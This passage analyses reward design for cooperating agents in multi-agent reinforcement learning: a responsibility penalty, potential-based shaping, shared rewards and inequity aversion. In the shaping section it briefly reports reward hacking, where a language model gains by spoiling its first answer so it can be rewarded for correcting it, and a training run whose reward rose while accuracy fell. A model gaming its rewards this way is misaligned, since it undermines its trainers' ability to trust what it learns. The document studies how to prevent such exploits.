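| Probability of a random action, at the start | 0.9 |
| Probability of a random action, at the end | 0.005 |
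| Exploration steps | 1,000 |
| Blending rate for the second network | 0.005 |
| Steps between updates of the second network | 500 |

The last two settings are normally alternatives, and the paper does not explain how they work together. If the 1,000 exploration steps are the time constant of the exponential decay, as is usual, only about 1% of actions are random after 5,000 steps. At the final rate, a forager makes a random throw about once in 1,200 steps, usually when nobody needs a berry. Foragers that have not learned to share by then would have few chances to discover it by accident.

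### What the training runs showed

Collins and colleagues compared pairs of foragers trained with the penalty against a single baseline, pairs trained in the same way on berries alone. They ran each version with three random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run) and measured episode length, which is how long the pair survived. They smoothed the results over 1,000 episodes and plotted them against the total number of training steps.

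The baseline pairs survived longer early in training, but from about a million steps onward the penalised pairs survived longer on average. Collins and colleagues take this as a promising sign that the penalty speeds up the learning of mutually beneficial cooperation. In a 2025 summary, Collins describes this as greater sample efficiency, meaning that the penalised agents needed less experience to learn to cooperate.

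This result concerns how quickly agents learned to cooperate when cooperation already benefited them. The researchers chose the settings so that foragers who shared could live longer and collect more berries, which would have given a perfect learner reason to share without any penalty. The experiment did not test whether the penalty can produce cooperation that is against an agent's long-term interest.

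The early disadvantage complicates the claim about speed. A penalised pair trained for only a few hundred thousand steps would have done worse than the baseline, so the method needs less experience only if the goal is a level of survival that the baseline reaches later. The paper does not explain the slow start. The penalty may be so large compared with the reward for a berry that it makes learning to find food harder early in training.

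The paper gives no numerical survival times and no statistical test, and with three seeds a test could not have shown much. Even if all three penalised runs had beaten all three baseline runs, an exact permutation test, which calculates how often chance alone would separate the six runs this completely, could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.1.

Episode length is also an indirect measure of cooperation. Collins and colleagues did not report how often the foragers threw berries, or how often a throw saved a life, so better foraging could account for some of the difference. The printed rules also allow a pair to survive without foraging. Since a successful throw uses none of the thrower's energy, two foragers with one berry each could throw them back and forth indefinitely without starving. They would earn no reward, but they would also incur no penalty, because neither would ever be helpless.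 Nothing suggests that any of the trained pairs did this, but a pair that did would have scored well on episode length. The paper's abstract describes greater returns for the penalised agents, but the paper's graph shows only survival.

Collins's 2025 summary goes further and describes the agents' learned strategies as optimal. The 2024 paper does not calculate the longest possible survival time for a pair, so its results cannot support that description. They support only the finding that, with these settings, the penalised pairs eventually survived longer than the baseline pairs.

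Having only one baseline also makes it hard to tell which part of the method made the difference. The penalty depends on need and ability, but a simpler rule, such as deducting 0.9 from the survivor whenever its neighbour dies, might have worked just as well. A comparison with that rule would show whether it helps to check that the survivor had food to spare.

Collins and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They tried one set each of environment and learning parameters, and note that the advantage might shrink against a baseline with better-tuned training or in groups of more than two. In 2025 Collins added that the method, whose hand-written rules fit only this environment, needs more experiments and analysis. He planned to repeat the experiments with other settings, including some that change how much foragers gain from sharing rather than foraging alone.

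### Later experiments with other settings

The same month, Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri mentioned some results with other settings in *EnvCraft*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025* (Du, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025). In experiments after the 2024 paper, their method unexpectedly led to poorer collective survival in some settings of the foraging world. This is the most important addition to the original result because it means a penalty for failing to help can leave the whole group worse off.

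The three researchers give no figures for these experiments and do not identify the settings. They conclude more generally that an added incentive interacts with the pressures already present in an environment, and that the outcome is hard to predict without understanding those pressures well. The rest of *EnvCraft* proposes software for studying this systematically by building simulated worlds from reusable parts whose settings a researcher can vary one at a time. The foraging world, now called CustomHarvest, has public code and an interface for trying out settings on foragers with fixed behaviour. Training new agents for every combination of settings would be impractical with the existing code, so the researchers propose running both the simulation and the training on graphics processors. They describe the new software as early-stage.

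No fuller account of the failures seems to have followed, and Collins does not appear to have published a doctoral thesis. His project page, *Daniel Collins*, gives only a working title, "Exploring Social Intelligence through Interactive Multi-Agent Games". The University of Bristol's page *Mr Daniel Collins* lists the 2024 paper as his most recent publication. The COIN workshop's *Papers Accepted for Presentation* for 2026 includes a paper he co-wrote on transparency and explainability in multi-agent systems, but nothing in its title connects it to the responsibility penalty.

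The penalty could do harm because the rules depend on whether the helper can reach its next meal after giving a berry away, but not on whether the receiver can. A revived forager has 2 units of energy. With two berries placed at random on the four-by-four grid, both are more than two steps away about 26% of the time, and the forager becomes helpless again before it can reach either. On an eight-by-eight grid, this would happen at least 65% of the time. A helper with food to spare would soon be responsible for the same neighbour again, and would have to give up another berry or incur another penalty. Food would keep going to a forager that could rarely use it to find more, until the helper had none to spare.

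## Penalising neglect, rewarding help, and what each one teaches

Collins and colleagues subtract a penalty for neglect, but adding an equal bonus for each rescue would have had the same effect at the moment of choice. Suppose a forager stands beside another that needs food, and helping reduces the first forager's reward by c. With a penalty P, helping is worth −c and walking on is worth −P, so the forager helps if P exceeds c. With a bonus B, helping is worth B − c and walking on is worth 0, so it helps if B exceeds c. If P and B are both 2, helping is better than walking on by 2 − c in either case.

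The penalty and the bonus give different values to meeting an agent in need. Under the penalty, a meeting lowers the forager's reward by c or P, whichever is smaller. Under a bonus B larger than c, it raises the reward by B − c. Q-learning passes the value of a state back to the actions that lead there, so a forager trained for long enough will learn to avoid agents in need under the penalty and to approach them under the bonus.

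### How a penalty can teach avoidance

Suppose the forager can gather food worth 4 near the agent in need, or 3.5 elsewhere. Helping lowers its reward by 1, and the penalty for neglect lowers it by 2. If it goes near, it ends with 4 − 1 = 3 by helping or 4 − 2 = 2 by walking past. It therefore stays away, where it gets 3.5. A selfish forager would have gone near and taken the 4 without helping, so the penalty leaves the forager with 0.5 less food and the agent in need still without help.

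Raising the penalty does not fix this. Once P exceeds c, a forager that goes near will help and never incur P, so going near is worth 3 whether P is 2 or 200. Lowering the penalty doesn't work either. Below 0.5, the forager goes near and accepts the penalty, and between 0.5 and 1 it prefers to stay away. No penalty produces help in this example, because the better food nearby adds only 0.5 to the forager's reward and helping subtracts 1. This holds however the penalty is set, including from human data, as in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026).

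A learner can also end up avoiding others even when its best policy is to go near and help. If the food nearby rises to 5, helping is worth 4, which beats the 3.5 available elsewhere. But a forager that has only ever walked past has found that going near is worth 3, so it starts to stay away and seldom returns to learn that helping is worth more. A bonus avoids this problem because a forager that has never tried helping still goes near for the food and keeps getting chances to try.

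A forager in the foraging experiment can avoid responsibility for others by storing no berries, because it then never counts as able to help. Keeping its distance wouldn't work, since it can throw a berry right across the grid. If it waited beside each berry and picked it up only when it was down to its last unit of energy, it would eat the berry at once and never have a responsibility to violate. It would collect fewer berries this way, but one penalty is as large as the reward for nine berries. It's impossible to tell from the published survival times whether any forager learned to do this.

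### How a bonus can teach an agent to wait for trouble

If a bonus of 2 replaces the penalty, going near and helping is worth 4 − 1 + 2 = 5, so the forager does both, as the designer wanted.

Now suppose the forager meets the other agent a little earlier, while that agent is running low but can still look after itself. Preventing the need earns no bonus, but letting the other agent fall into need and then rescuing it earns 2 − 1 = 1. Repeating this over a long episode could earn more than foraging does. The forager could also make the need arise sooner by taking the berries the other agent was heading for. A penalised forager, by contrast, loses 1 whenever a need arises within its reach, so it would give up anything less than 1 to prevent it.

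Shaping rewards have produced this kind of loop before. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

A recent case is closer to the rescue cycle. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a language model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge that argument and then give a final answer. They reward the model for correcting a flawed first answer, so it can gain by making its first answer worse and then correcting it. They report seeing this exploit in their own codebase. The model both causes the problem and solves it, which makes the cycle easier to complete than in the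 foragers' world, where another agent has the need.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without creating either distortion. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Let Φ be −2 while an agent in need is within the forager's reach and 0 otherwise, and set γ to 1. The forager then receives the following shaping rewards.

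| What happens | F |
|---|---|
| An agent in need comes within reach | −2 |
| The need continues and the forager stays | 0 |
| The forager helps and the need ends | +2 |
| The forager walks out of reach | +2 |

A cycle of need and rescue now brings −2 and then +2. These shaping rewards cancel, and helping still reduces the forager's own reward, so it no longer gains by creating need. Avoidance disappears too, because the forager regains on leaving whatever it lost on arriving. But it regains the 2 whether it helps or walks off. Going near and helping is worth 3, staying away 3.5, and going near and walking past 4, so the best policy is again the selfish one.

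| Added reward | Best policy | Total reward | Food kept | Gain from one cycle of need and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go near, walk past | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Penalty of 2 | Stay away | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Bonus of 2 | Go near, help | 5 | 3 | +1 |
| Potential-based | Go near, walk past | 4 | 4 | −1 |

Only the bonus gets the other agent fed, and it does so by making the forager act in ways that leave it with less food. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) raise this as a general objection to intrinsic rewards, which can promote cooperation but which a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt. A forager that cared only about food would accept the potential-based reward and refuse the other two.

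The cancellation does not depend on the numbers in the example. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can change where it started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. As Klassen points out, this preserves nearly optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

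With γ at 0.99, the individual rewards are different but still cancel. The forager loses 1.98 when it comes within reach, gains 0.02 for a step spent waiting, and gains 2 when it helps on the step after that. The two gains are worth 0.0198 and 1.9602 when discounted back to the first step, and they add up to exactly the 1.98 that was lost.

The condition on the final state matters. If an episode ends while the forager is still beside an agent in need, and the program leaves Φ at −2, the forager never gets back the 2 it lost. Walking past is then worth 2, helping 3, and staying away 3.5. These are the same values as under the plain penalty, so the forager again does best by staying away.

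Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some environment unless the designer knows more about that environment. The responsibility penalty of Collins and colleagues is not potential-based. Without discounting, potential-based rewards must sum to zero whenever the world returns to an earlier state. Two foragers can go through a violation and a late rescue and return to the same positions, energy and stores without recovering the 0.9. So the penalty can change which policy is best. It has to if the aim is to produce help that would not otherwise increase the helper's reward, but nothing guarantees that the new best policy is the one the designer intended.

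### A head start for cooperation that already pays

Potential-based shaping can change the course of learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner receiving these rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with Φ(s) added to its value estimates. The designer in effect gives the agent a first guess, which experience can later correct.

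The potential above does little to speed up helping, because it gives the forager back its 2 as promptly for walking away as for helping. A better choice is to set Φ to −2 whenever the neighbour is helpless or dead, wherever the forager is. A successful throw then brings +2 at once, while a forager that walks on gets nothing back until the neighbour recovers some other way or the episode ends. The best policy is the same under both potentials, but only the second guides an inexperienced forager towards helping.

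In the foraging experiment, where agents already benefited from sharing, a potential-based reward might have sped up learning without the risk of distorting the outcome, but Collins and colleagues did not try one.

With several learners, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so "the best policy" is no longer well defined. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts every return an agent could get by the same −Φ(s₀), so its best replies stay the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, added the converse, that an added reward of any other form may change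 the equilibria of some game.

Most games have several equilibria, though, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game in which the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 9 and a gamble. In the gamble, both agents get 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of cases. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. One that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero, but the agents then settled on the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when Devlin and Kudenko gave them a bonus of 30 for it. That bonus was not potential-based, and it led the agents to an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game.

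Such shaping can bring agents to a cooperative equilibrium that they would often have missed without it, but it cannot make cooperation an equilibrium where it wasn't one already.

*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) gives an example of both halves of this. Its payoffs are those of the food-sharing table in the background section plus 1, so mutual cooperation earns each player 3 per round and mutual defection earns 1. Each player remembers the last round. The potential comes from a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Two copies of Pavlov form a cooperative equilibrium.

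Against an ordinary Q-learner, the shaped learner averaged 2.25 per round at the 25th percentile of 1,000 runs, compared with 1.51 for an unshaped one. The medians were almost identical (2.79 and 2.78), so shaping mainly improved the runs that would otherwise have gone badly. The benefit also seemed to depend on how fast the opponent learned. But against an opponent that always cooperates, the shaped learner defected at nearly every opportunity and earned 3.97 per round, the same as the unshaped one. Like that opponent, a starving forager has no way to penalise neglect. If helping it does not increase the helper's long-run reward, potential-based shaping will not protect it.

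### Repairs, and what they require

A designer who wants agents to help when the existing reward doesn't already favour it has to change the best policy, and so has to give up the guarantee that this policy stays the same. The designer then has to look for a reward that makes helping better than neglect without giving the agent much reason to seek out others in need or to avoid them.

One option is to combine the two signals, with a penalty for neglect and a bonus that returns most of what a forager gives up by helping. With a bonus of 0.8 and a penalty of 2, going near and helping is worth 3.8, walking past 2 and staying away 3.5. The forager therefore goes near and helps, and a cycle of need and rescue leaves it 0.2 worse off. Any bonus between 0.5 and 1 would work here. But it is difficult to know how much a forager gives up with a berry, because that depends on how hungry it is and how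 far away the next one is. If a rescue takes less than 0.8 from the forager, a fixed bonus of 0.8 leaves it better off than before, and it would have reason to create such emergencies.

The reward that Abbasloo and Cheng report using strikes a similar balance. A correct first answer earns 1, and keeping it to the end earns another 1. If the first answer and the argument against it are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2. Apart from a smaller reward for judging the argument correctly, which is available in every case, recovering from failure therefore earns no more than being right throughout. Recovering by adopting a correct answer from the opposing argument earns only 1. First-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% in one of the models they trained and from 27.0% to 36.9% in the other, as expected if neither model was spoiling its first answers, though accuracy also rose under ordinary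 training.

Another option is to penalise avoidable absence. If the forager also loses 2 for staying away from an agent it could have helped, staying away is worth 1.5 and going near to help, at 3, becomes its best choice. The program then has to determine whether the forager knew or could have known of the need, and whether it could have arrived in time. Even then, the forager could avoid the penalty by leaving before any need arises, so that it really is too far away to help in time. Preventing this means comparing where the forager is with where it would have been without the penalty, which requires a model of a second, selfish forager. In the foraging experiment, the same fix would mean penalising a forager for food it could have had to spare but chose not to collect.

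The corresponding fix for the bonus is to reward an agent only for relieving need it did not cause. If "cause" covers only the agent's own actions, a forager that takes its neighbour's berries gets no bonus for then helping, but one that watches its neighbour run low can still collect a bonus for every rescue. To stop this, the rule would have to exclude any need the forager could have prevented, which is close to passive responsibility as Parker and colleagues define it. But a forager with stored berries can prevent nearly every need by giving one away early, so a strict version of the rule would leave few rescues to reward. It would also give no bonus to a forager that overlooked a problem and then did its best to put it right.

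Penalising the forager for preventable need works better than withholding the bonus. Suppose the forager loses 2 when its neighbour falls into a need it could have prevented, and gains 2 for any rescue. It then loses 1 overall if it lets a need arise in order to end it, but still gains 5 by going near to help an agent whose need arose by chance. A forager that has let a need arise still has a reason to end it. This scheme resembles the potential-based reward, except that the forager does not get its 2 back for walking away. The scheme still depends on judging which needs the forager could have prevented, and the forager gains 1 each time it lets a need arise that is wrongly classed as unpreventable.

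*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends rewarding a model's desirable behaviour only when its answer is also correct. In the training it describes, the model earned separate rewards for each, and the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Adjusting the weights on the two rewards only moved the problem elsewhere. A similar condition for the foragers would fail if it checked the neighbour's health only after the rescue, because a rescued neighbour is in good health after every manufactured emergency. The check would have to cover the whole episode and count how long the neighbour spent in need.

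The program could then penalise the forager directly for the time its neighbour spends in need, with no bonus and no test of who caused the need. Staying away would not reduce the penalty, and neither would an emergency followed by a rescue. But the program would also penalise the forager for need it could do nothing about, so the forager's reward would no longer depend on whether it was responsible.

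## How the signal differs from shared rewards and inequity aversion

A penalty for the time a neighbour spends in need depends on how the neighbour is doing, regardless of who could have helped. Researchers have based several intrinsic rewards on the same principle, mostly using other agents' payoffs to measure how they are doing. These rewards include no test of whether another agent needed help, or whether the learning agent could have helped but didn't. They are supported by far more experimental evidence than the responsibility penalty.

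### Adding other agents' payoffs

The simplest is the shared reward, which adds other agents' payoffs to the agent's own:

Uᵢ = rᵢ + w Σ rⱼ

The sum covers all other agents, and w sets how much their payoffs count. When w is 1, every agent maximises the group's total payoff. Du and colleagues also describe a version in which each agent has its own, possibly private, reward function and the group tries to maximise the average. With a fixed number of agents, the average ranks outcomes in the same order as the total.

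If helping reduces the helper's reward by c and raises another agent's reward by b, a shared reward favours helping when wb is greater than c. In the food-sharing dilemma from the background section, c is 1 and b is 3, so any w above one third makes sharing the better choice.

Learning from a shared reward is harder. Du and colleagues explain that if one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, neither can tell from the single number they both receive which of them earned it. The problem grows with the size of the group. If the rewards of ten agents fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, their total has ten times the variance of one agent's reward, so an agent needs about ten times as much experience to detect an effect of a given size from its own action.

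Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, mention another difficulty, the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent learns to do little because its teammates' work earns the reward anyway. The paper instead uses inequity aversion, a preference that economists had used to explain why people cooperate.

### Penalising unequal payoffs

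Inequity aversion lowers an agent's utility when payoffs are unequal, whatever caused the gap. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed this formula for it in 1999:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

N is the number of agents, and both sums run over the others. The weight α applies when the agent is behind and β when it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people. If α is 0.5, β is 0.3, and two agents receive rewards of 10 and 1, the first has a utility of 10 − 0.3 × 9 = 7.3 and the second has 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5.

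Hughes and colleagues call the two terms simplified models of envy and guilt. An agent can feel this kind of guilt without having done anything wrong, since a lead that came from luck costs it as much as one that came from taking more than its share. (Guilt aversion is a different preference, which depends on what the other agent expected to get.)

The formula assumes that everyone's payoffs arrive together. In a longer game, an agent that has just picked an apple would count as ahead for one step and level again on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

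eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. The agent receives its own reward r at each step, but the program computes the two penalties from the gaps between these smoothed totals, which every agent can observe. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent picks it and as 0.56 five steps later. Its contributions over all steps sum to about 9.2, so a small weight can have a large effect. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With these values of γ and λ, a β of 0.05 would reduce an agent's reward by a total of about 0.46 for a lead of one apple.

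They tested groups of five agents in Clean Up and Harvest. Each apple was worth 1, and agents could also fine one another by firing a beam. Selfish learners failed in both games. The two kinds of inequity aversion succeeded in different ones:

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Dislike of being ahead** | Large improvement | Small improvement |
| **Dislike of being behind** | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

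In Clean Up, an agent that dislikes being ahead can close the gap by cleaning the river, because that grows apples for the others. In the groups that succeeded, two of the five agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. Disliking being behind did not help, probably because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, where agents must hold back from picking, a single agent that disliked being behind could keep the orchard alive by fining agents that picked too much, but the group lost much of its reward to these fines.

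Inequity aversion also stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed its penalties. They conclude that it works as an early warning, because overpicking immediately creates a gap between agents' rewards but empties the orchard only later. The responsibility penalty can come up to six steps after the first chance to help, and Collins and colleagues did not test an earlier penalty.

Agents that dislike being ahead are also easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues found that most of the group had to share this dislike for it to work. They warn that designers must choose carefully which agents have which preference, particularly in games with asymmetric outcomes.

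### Widening the agent's self

Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022), in *Computational Transcendence*, arrive at a form of shared reward from an idea about identity. People often identify with a family or a country and treat its interests as their own. Deshmukh and Srinivasa give each agent a set of others it identifies with, a "semantic distance" d to each of them, and an elasticity γ between 0 and 1 (this γ is not the discount factor). The agent belongs to its own set, at distance 0. Its utility is

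u = Σ γ^d(o) π(o) / Σ γ^d(o)

where π(o) is the payoff of member o and both sums run over the whole set. For two agents at distance 1, this becomes

u_A = (a + γb) / (1 + γ)

where a and b are their payoffs. Dividing by 1 + γ does not change which option is best, so A chooses as it would under a shared reward with w equal to γ.

The first test is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each agent gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. When an agent thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating has the higher expected utility once γ exceeds one third. At γ = 1, the usual expected utilities swap, giving 5.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting.

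The threshold depends on A's guess that the other agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If A knows the other agent will cooperate, defecting remains better until γ exceeds two thirds. If A knows the other agent will defect, cooperating becomes better once γ exceeds one ninth. An agent with γ at 0.5 would therefore cooperate with a known defector and exploit a known cooperator, which is close to the opposite of what most people would call responsible.

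A second game has three players, each of whom chooses H or T. If all choose H, each gets 6. Two players can collude by choosing T, which gives them 10 each and leaves the third with 2. A player who chooses T alone gets 1, and if all three choose T, they get nothing. With no elasticity, T has a slightly higher expected payoff than H (5.25 against 5), but H overtakes it as elasticity rises. The total payoff is 22 when two players collude and 18 when all choose H, so players who cared only about the total would have no reason to stop colluding. Deshmukh and Srinivasa prefer to judge outcomes by multiplying the payoffs, which favours equal shares and gives 216 when all choose H against 200 when two collude.

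Their main experiment simulates a network of 100 agents that pass messages for one another. A delivered message is worth 10 to its sender, and a dropped one costs the sender 10. Passing a message on has a base cost of 1 and earns the intermediary nothing. Ignoring other loads on the intermediary, forwarding has the higher utility when

γ^d ≥ 1 / (2 × 10) = 0.05

so even a faint identification with the sender is enough. This is help at small cost to the helper, the kind of case that implicit responsibility also covers. Agents chose between forwarding and dropping at random, with probabilities that depended on the two utilities. As elasticity rose, the share of messages they forwarded went from a minority to nearly all. Under simple reciprocity, by comparison, about half the messages were lost.

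In another version, agents adjusted their own elasticity, and nearly every message got through regardless of the starting value. However, the update rule as printed can only raise elasticity, so some increase was bound to happen. The rule raises it by more when an agent receives more than it gives.

Deshmukh and Srinivasa also made the best-connected 20% of agents purely selfish. The network still forwarded most messages, and the other agents increased their distance from the selfish ones. But the selfish agents earned more real payoff than the agents that carried their messages. The cooperators had higher totals only when these included the "virtual" utility they got from other agents' success.

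*The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) extended the model so that an agent can also care about strangers it is connected to through others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma among 25 agents with the same payoffs as before, mutual cooperation became much more common as elasticity rose.

| Elasticity | Games ending in mutual cooperation | Average reward per agent |
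|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 22% | 18,031 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 64% | 26,125 |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 83% | 27,803 |

The boundaries between the three ranges are very near one third and two thirds, the thresholds for agents at distance 1, although distances in the network varied. Agents with medium elasticity earned 94% as much as those with high elasticity. These averages come from networks with randomly placed links. In networks with tight clusters or a few large hubs, some agents earned high rewards and many earned very little.

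Both papers use "responsible" to describe the resulting behaviour. Deshmukh and Srinivasa define it as choosing the action that serves collective welfare when a selfish one would bring the agent more reward. The utility formula does not depend on whether the agent was the one who could have helped.

### The same choices under three rewards

Suppose agent A may be able to help agent B. Under the shared reward, A maximises the sum of their payoffs. Under inequity aversion, A loses 0.5 for each unit its payoff is below B's and 0.3 for each unit it is above. Under the responsibility penalty, A loses 2 if B needs help and A could provide it by giving up at most 2 units of payoff, but does not. This limit makes explicit the idea that helping should require only a small sacrifice, which the code of Collins and colleagues does not test directly.

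Each pair in the table gives A's payoff and then B's. Each of the last three columns gives the value to A of doing nothing and then of helping.

| Situation | A does nothing | A helps | Shared reward | Inequity aversion | Responsibility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help is cheap | 10, 1 | 9, 6 | 11, 15: **helps** | 7.3, 8.1: **helps** | 8, 9: **helps** |
| B is out of reach | 10, 1 | Not possible | 11 | 7.3 | 10 |
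| A is poorer, but B is trapped | 3, 6 | 2, 11 | 9, 13: **helps** | 1.5, −2.5: refuses | 1, 2: **helps** |
| Help is costly | 10, 1 | 4, 8 | 11, 12: **helps** | 7.3, 2: refuses | 10, 4: refuses |

When helping requires only a small sacrifice, all three rewards lead to the same choice. In three of the four situations, doing nothing leaves payoffs of 10 and 1. The shared reward is 11 and inequity aversion gives 7.3 in all three, because both use only the final payoffs. The responsibility penalty depends on what A could have done but didn't, so it gives 8 when A could have helped with a small sacrifice and 10 when B was out of reach or helping required too large a sacrifice.

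Inequity aversion therefore costs A 2.7 when B is out of reach, although A has neglected nobody. The responsibility penalty costs it nothing.

In the trapped-agent example, the agent in need is not the poorer one: B has twice as much as A but cannot get free without help, and A could release it at a cost of 1. An inequity-averse A refuses because helping would put it further behind. When A is behind, giving up c to provide b changes its utility by −c − α(b + c), which is negative for any positive weight α and cost c. If A is ahead and stays ahead, the change is −c + β(b + c), so A helps when b/c is greater than (1 − β)/β. With β at 0.3, the benefit to B must be more than about 2.33 times the cost to A.

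An inequity-averse A would also give up some of its own payoff to make B worse off. At payoffs of 3 and 6, A's utility is 1.5. If A could give up 0.5 to cut B's payoff to 3, it would have 2.5, with a gap of 0.5, and its utility would rise to 2.25. Neither the shared reward nor the responsibility penalty gives A a reason to do this. The fines in Harvest came from the same dislike of being behind, and they restrained greedy agents. But when an agent is ahead for a reason other than greed, the same motive can lead others to punish it even if it is cooperating.

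### When agents have unequal opportunities

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness over Equality* by giving agents unequal rewards for the same behaviour. They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's previous conviction adds five years to any sentence. If that player defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. An equality-based reward would treat the cooperator as the advantaged player, even though its partner betrayed it.

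The first environment, Coins, has two agents, each with its own colour of coin. In the standard game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In the unequal version, the poorer agent earns 0.5 per coin and the richer agent earns 1.5. The richer agent loses 3 when the poorer one takes its coin, and the poorer agent loses 1 when the richer one does. If both agents pick up coins of either colour equally often, the gains and losses cancel. Selfish learners ended up with an average return of about zero.

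The second environment was Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Agents could "zap" each other, which removed the zapped agent for 25 steps. Demir and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners in both environments, with ten trials of each method. They compared inequity aversion and another payoff-based method, social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between others' average reward and its own departs from a target, here set to equality.

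In Harvest, inequity aversion punished the poorer agents so heavily that they stopped moving, and the richer agents collected the remaining apples. The values Demir and colleagues used (α = 3, β = 0.05 and λ = 0.9) help explain why. If all ten agents collected apples at the same rate, a poorer agent's penalty for being behind would average about 30 times its reward from apples, while a richer agent's penalty for being ahead would be only about a sixth of its reward. Standing still was probably a failure of learning rather than a good response to the penalty, since each apple a poorer agent picked would have narrowed the gap.

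Agents trained with social value orientation appeared to act more deliberately. Richer and poorer agents zapped equally often, but the richer ones spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues infer that the poorer agents were aiming at them. Removing a richer agent brings the rewards closer together, so the method gave poorer agents a reason to attack neighbours who might have been cooperating.

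Demir and colleagues made three changes to both methods. They scaled each agent's smoothed reward to the range between the lowest and highest values that agent had reached so far. They gave a heavier social weight, set by hand, to agents whose actions have more impact. They also had agents learn about others' rewards only from agents in view, who pass on what they know about the rest. With these changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own colour, and did so sooner than with ordinary inequity aversion. In Harvest, the poorer agents took part again and the targeted attacks stopped.

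The modified methods also did better when agents earned the same rewards but had unequal abilities, such as when some had a wider zapping beam. Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. They suggest that agents could learn the weights that are now set by hand.

The responsibility penalty does not compare payoffs, so it gives a poor agent no reason to attack a rich one. But unequal rewards could still distort its effect by putting more pressure to help on poorer agents. If one agent in the foraging experiment earned half the standard reward per berry and another earned one and a half times as much, the same penalty would equal the reward from 18 berries for the first and six for the second, instead of nine for both.

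### Rewards paid by other agents

In every row of the table where A can help, B gains more than A loses, so B could pay A for its help and still be better off. For example, when A loses little by helping, a payment of 2 would leave A with 11 and B with 4, compared with 10 and 1 if A did nothing. A selfish A would accept this without any intrinsic reward. Payment could work even when A loses 6 by helping, since B gains 7.

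Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the ability to make such payments. They added a gifting action to Harvest that splits a reward of 1 among the agents in front of the giver. The extra reward comes from another agent's decision, so it is not intrinsic. Lupu and Precup compared three ways to fund the gifts:

- In the zero-sum version, the giver loses 1 for each gift.
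- With a fixed budget, each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself.
- With a replenishable budget, an agent can give away 1 for every two apples it collects.

Ten agents learned under each version. Without gifts, the group went through a slump from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500, when the agents picked greedily and destroyed the apples. Both budgeted versions had the same slump. The zero-sum agents almost entirely avoided it and reached their best performance at about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

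Generosity was only a small part of the reason. Early in training, agents take many random actions, and a zero-sum agent loses 1 point of reward when it makes a random gift with anyone in range. Lupu and Precup think these agents therefore learned early to zap whoever was in front of them. That skill later kept the number of active pickers low enough for the apples to survive. They also found some evidence that gifts had encouraged restraint, because the zero-sum agents were slower to become greedy when tested without zapping or gifting. But agents in all three versions eventually almost stopped giving, since each did better by accepting gifts and making none.

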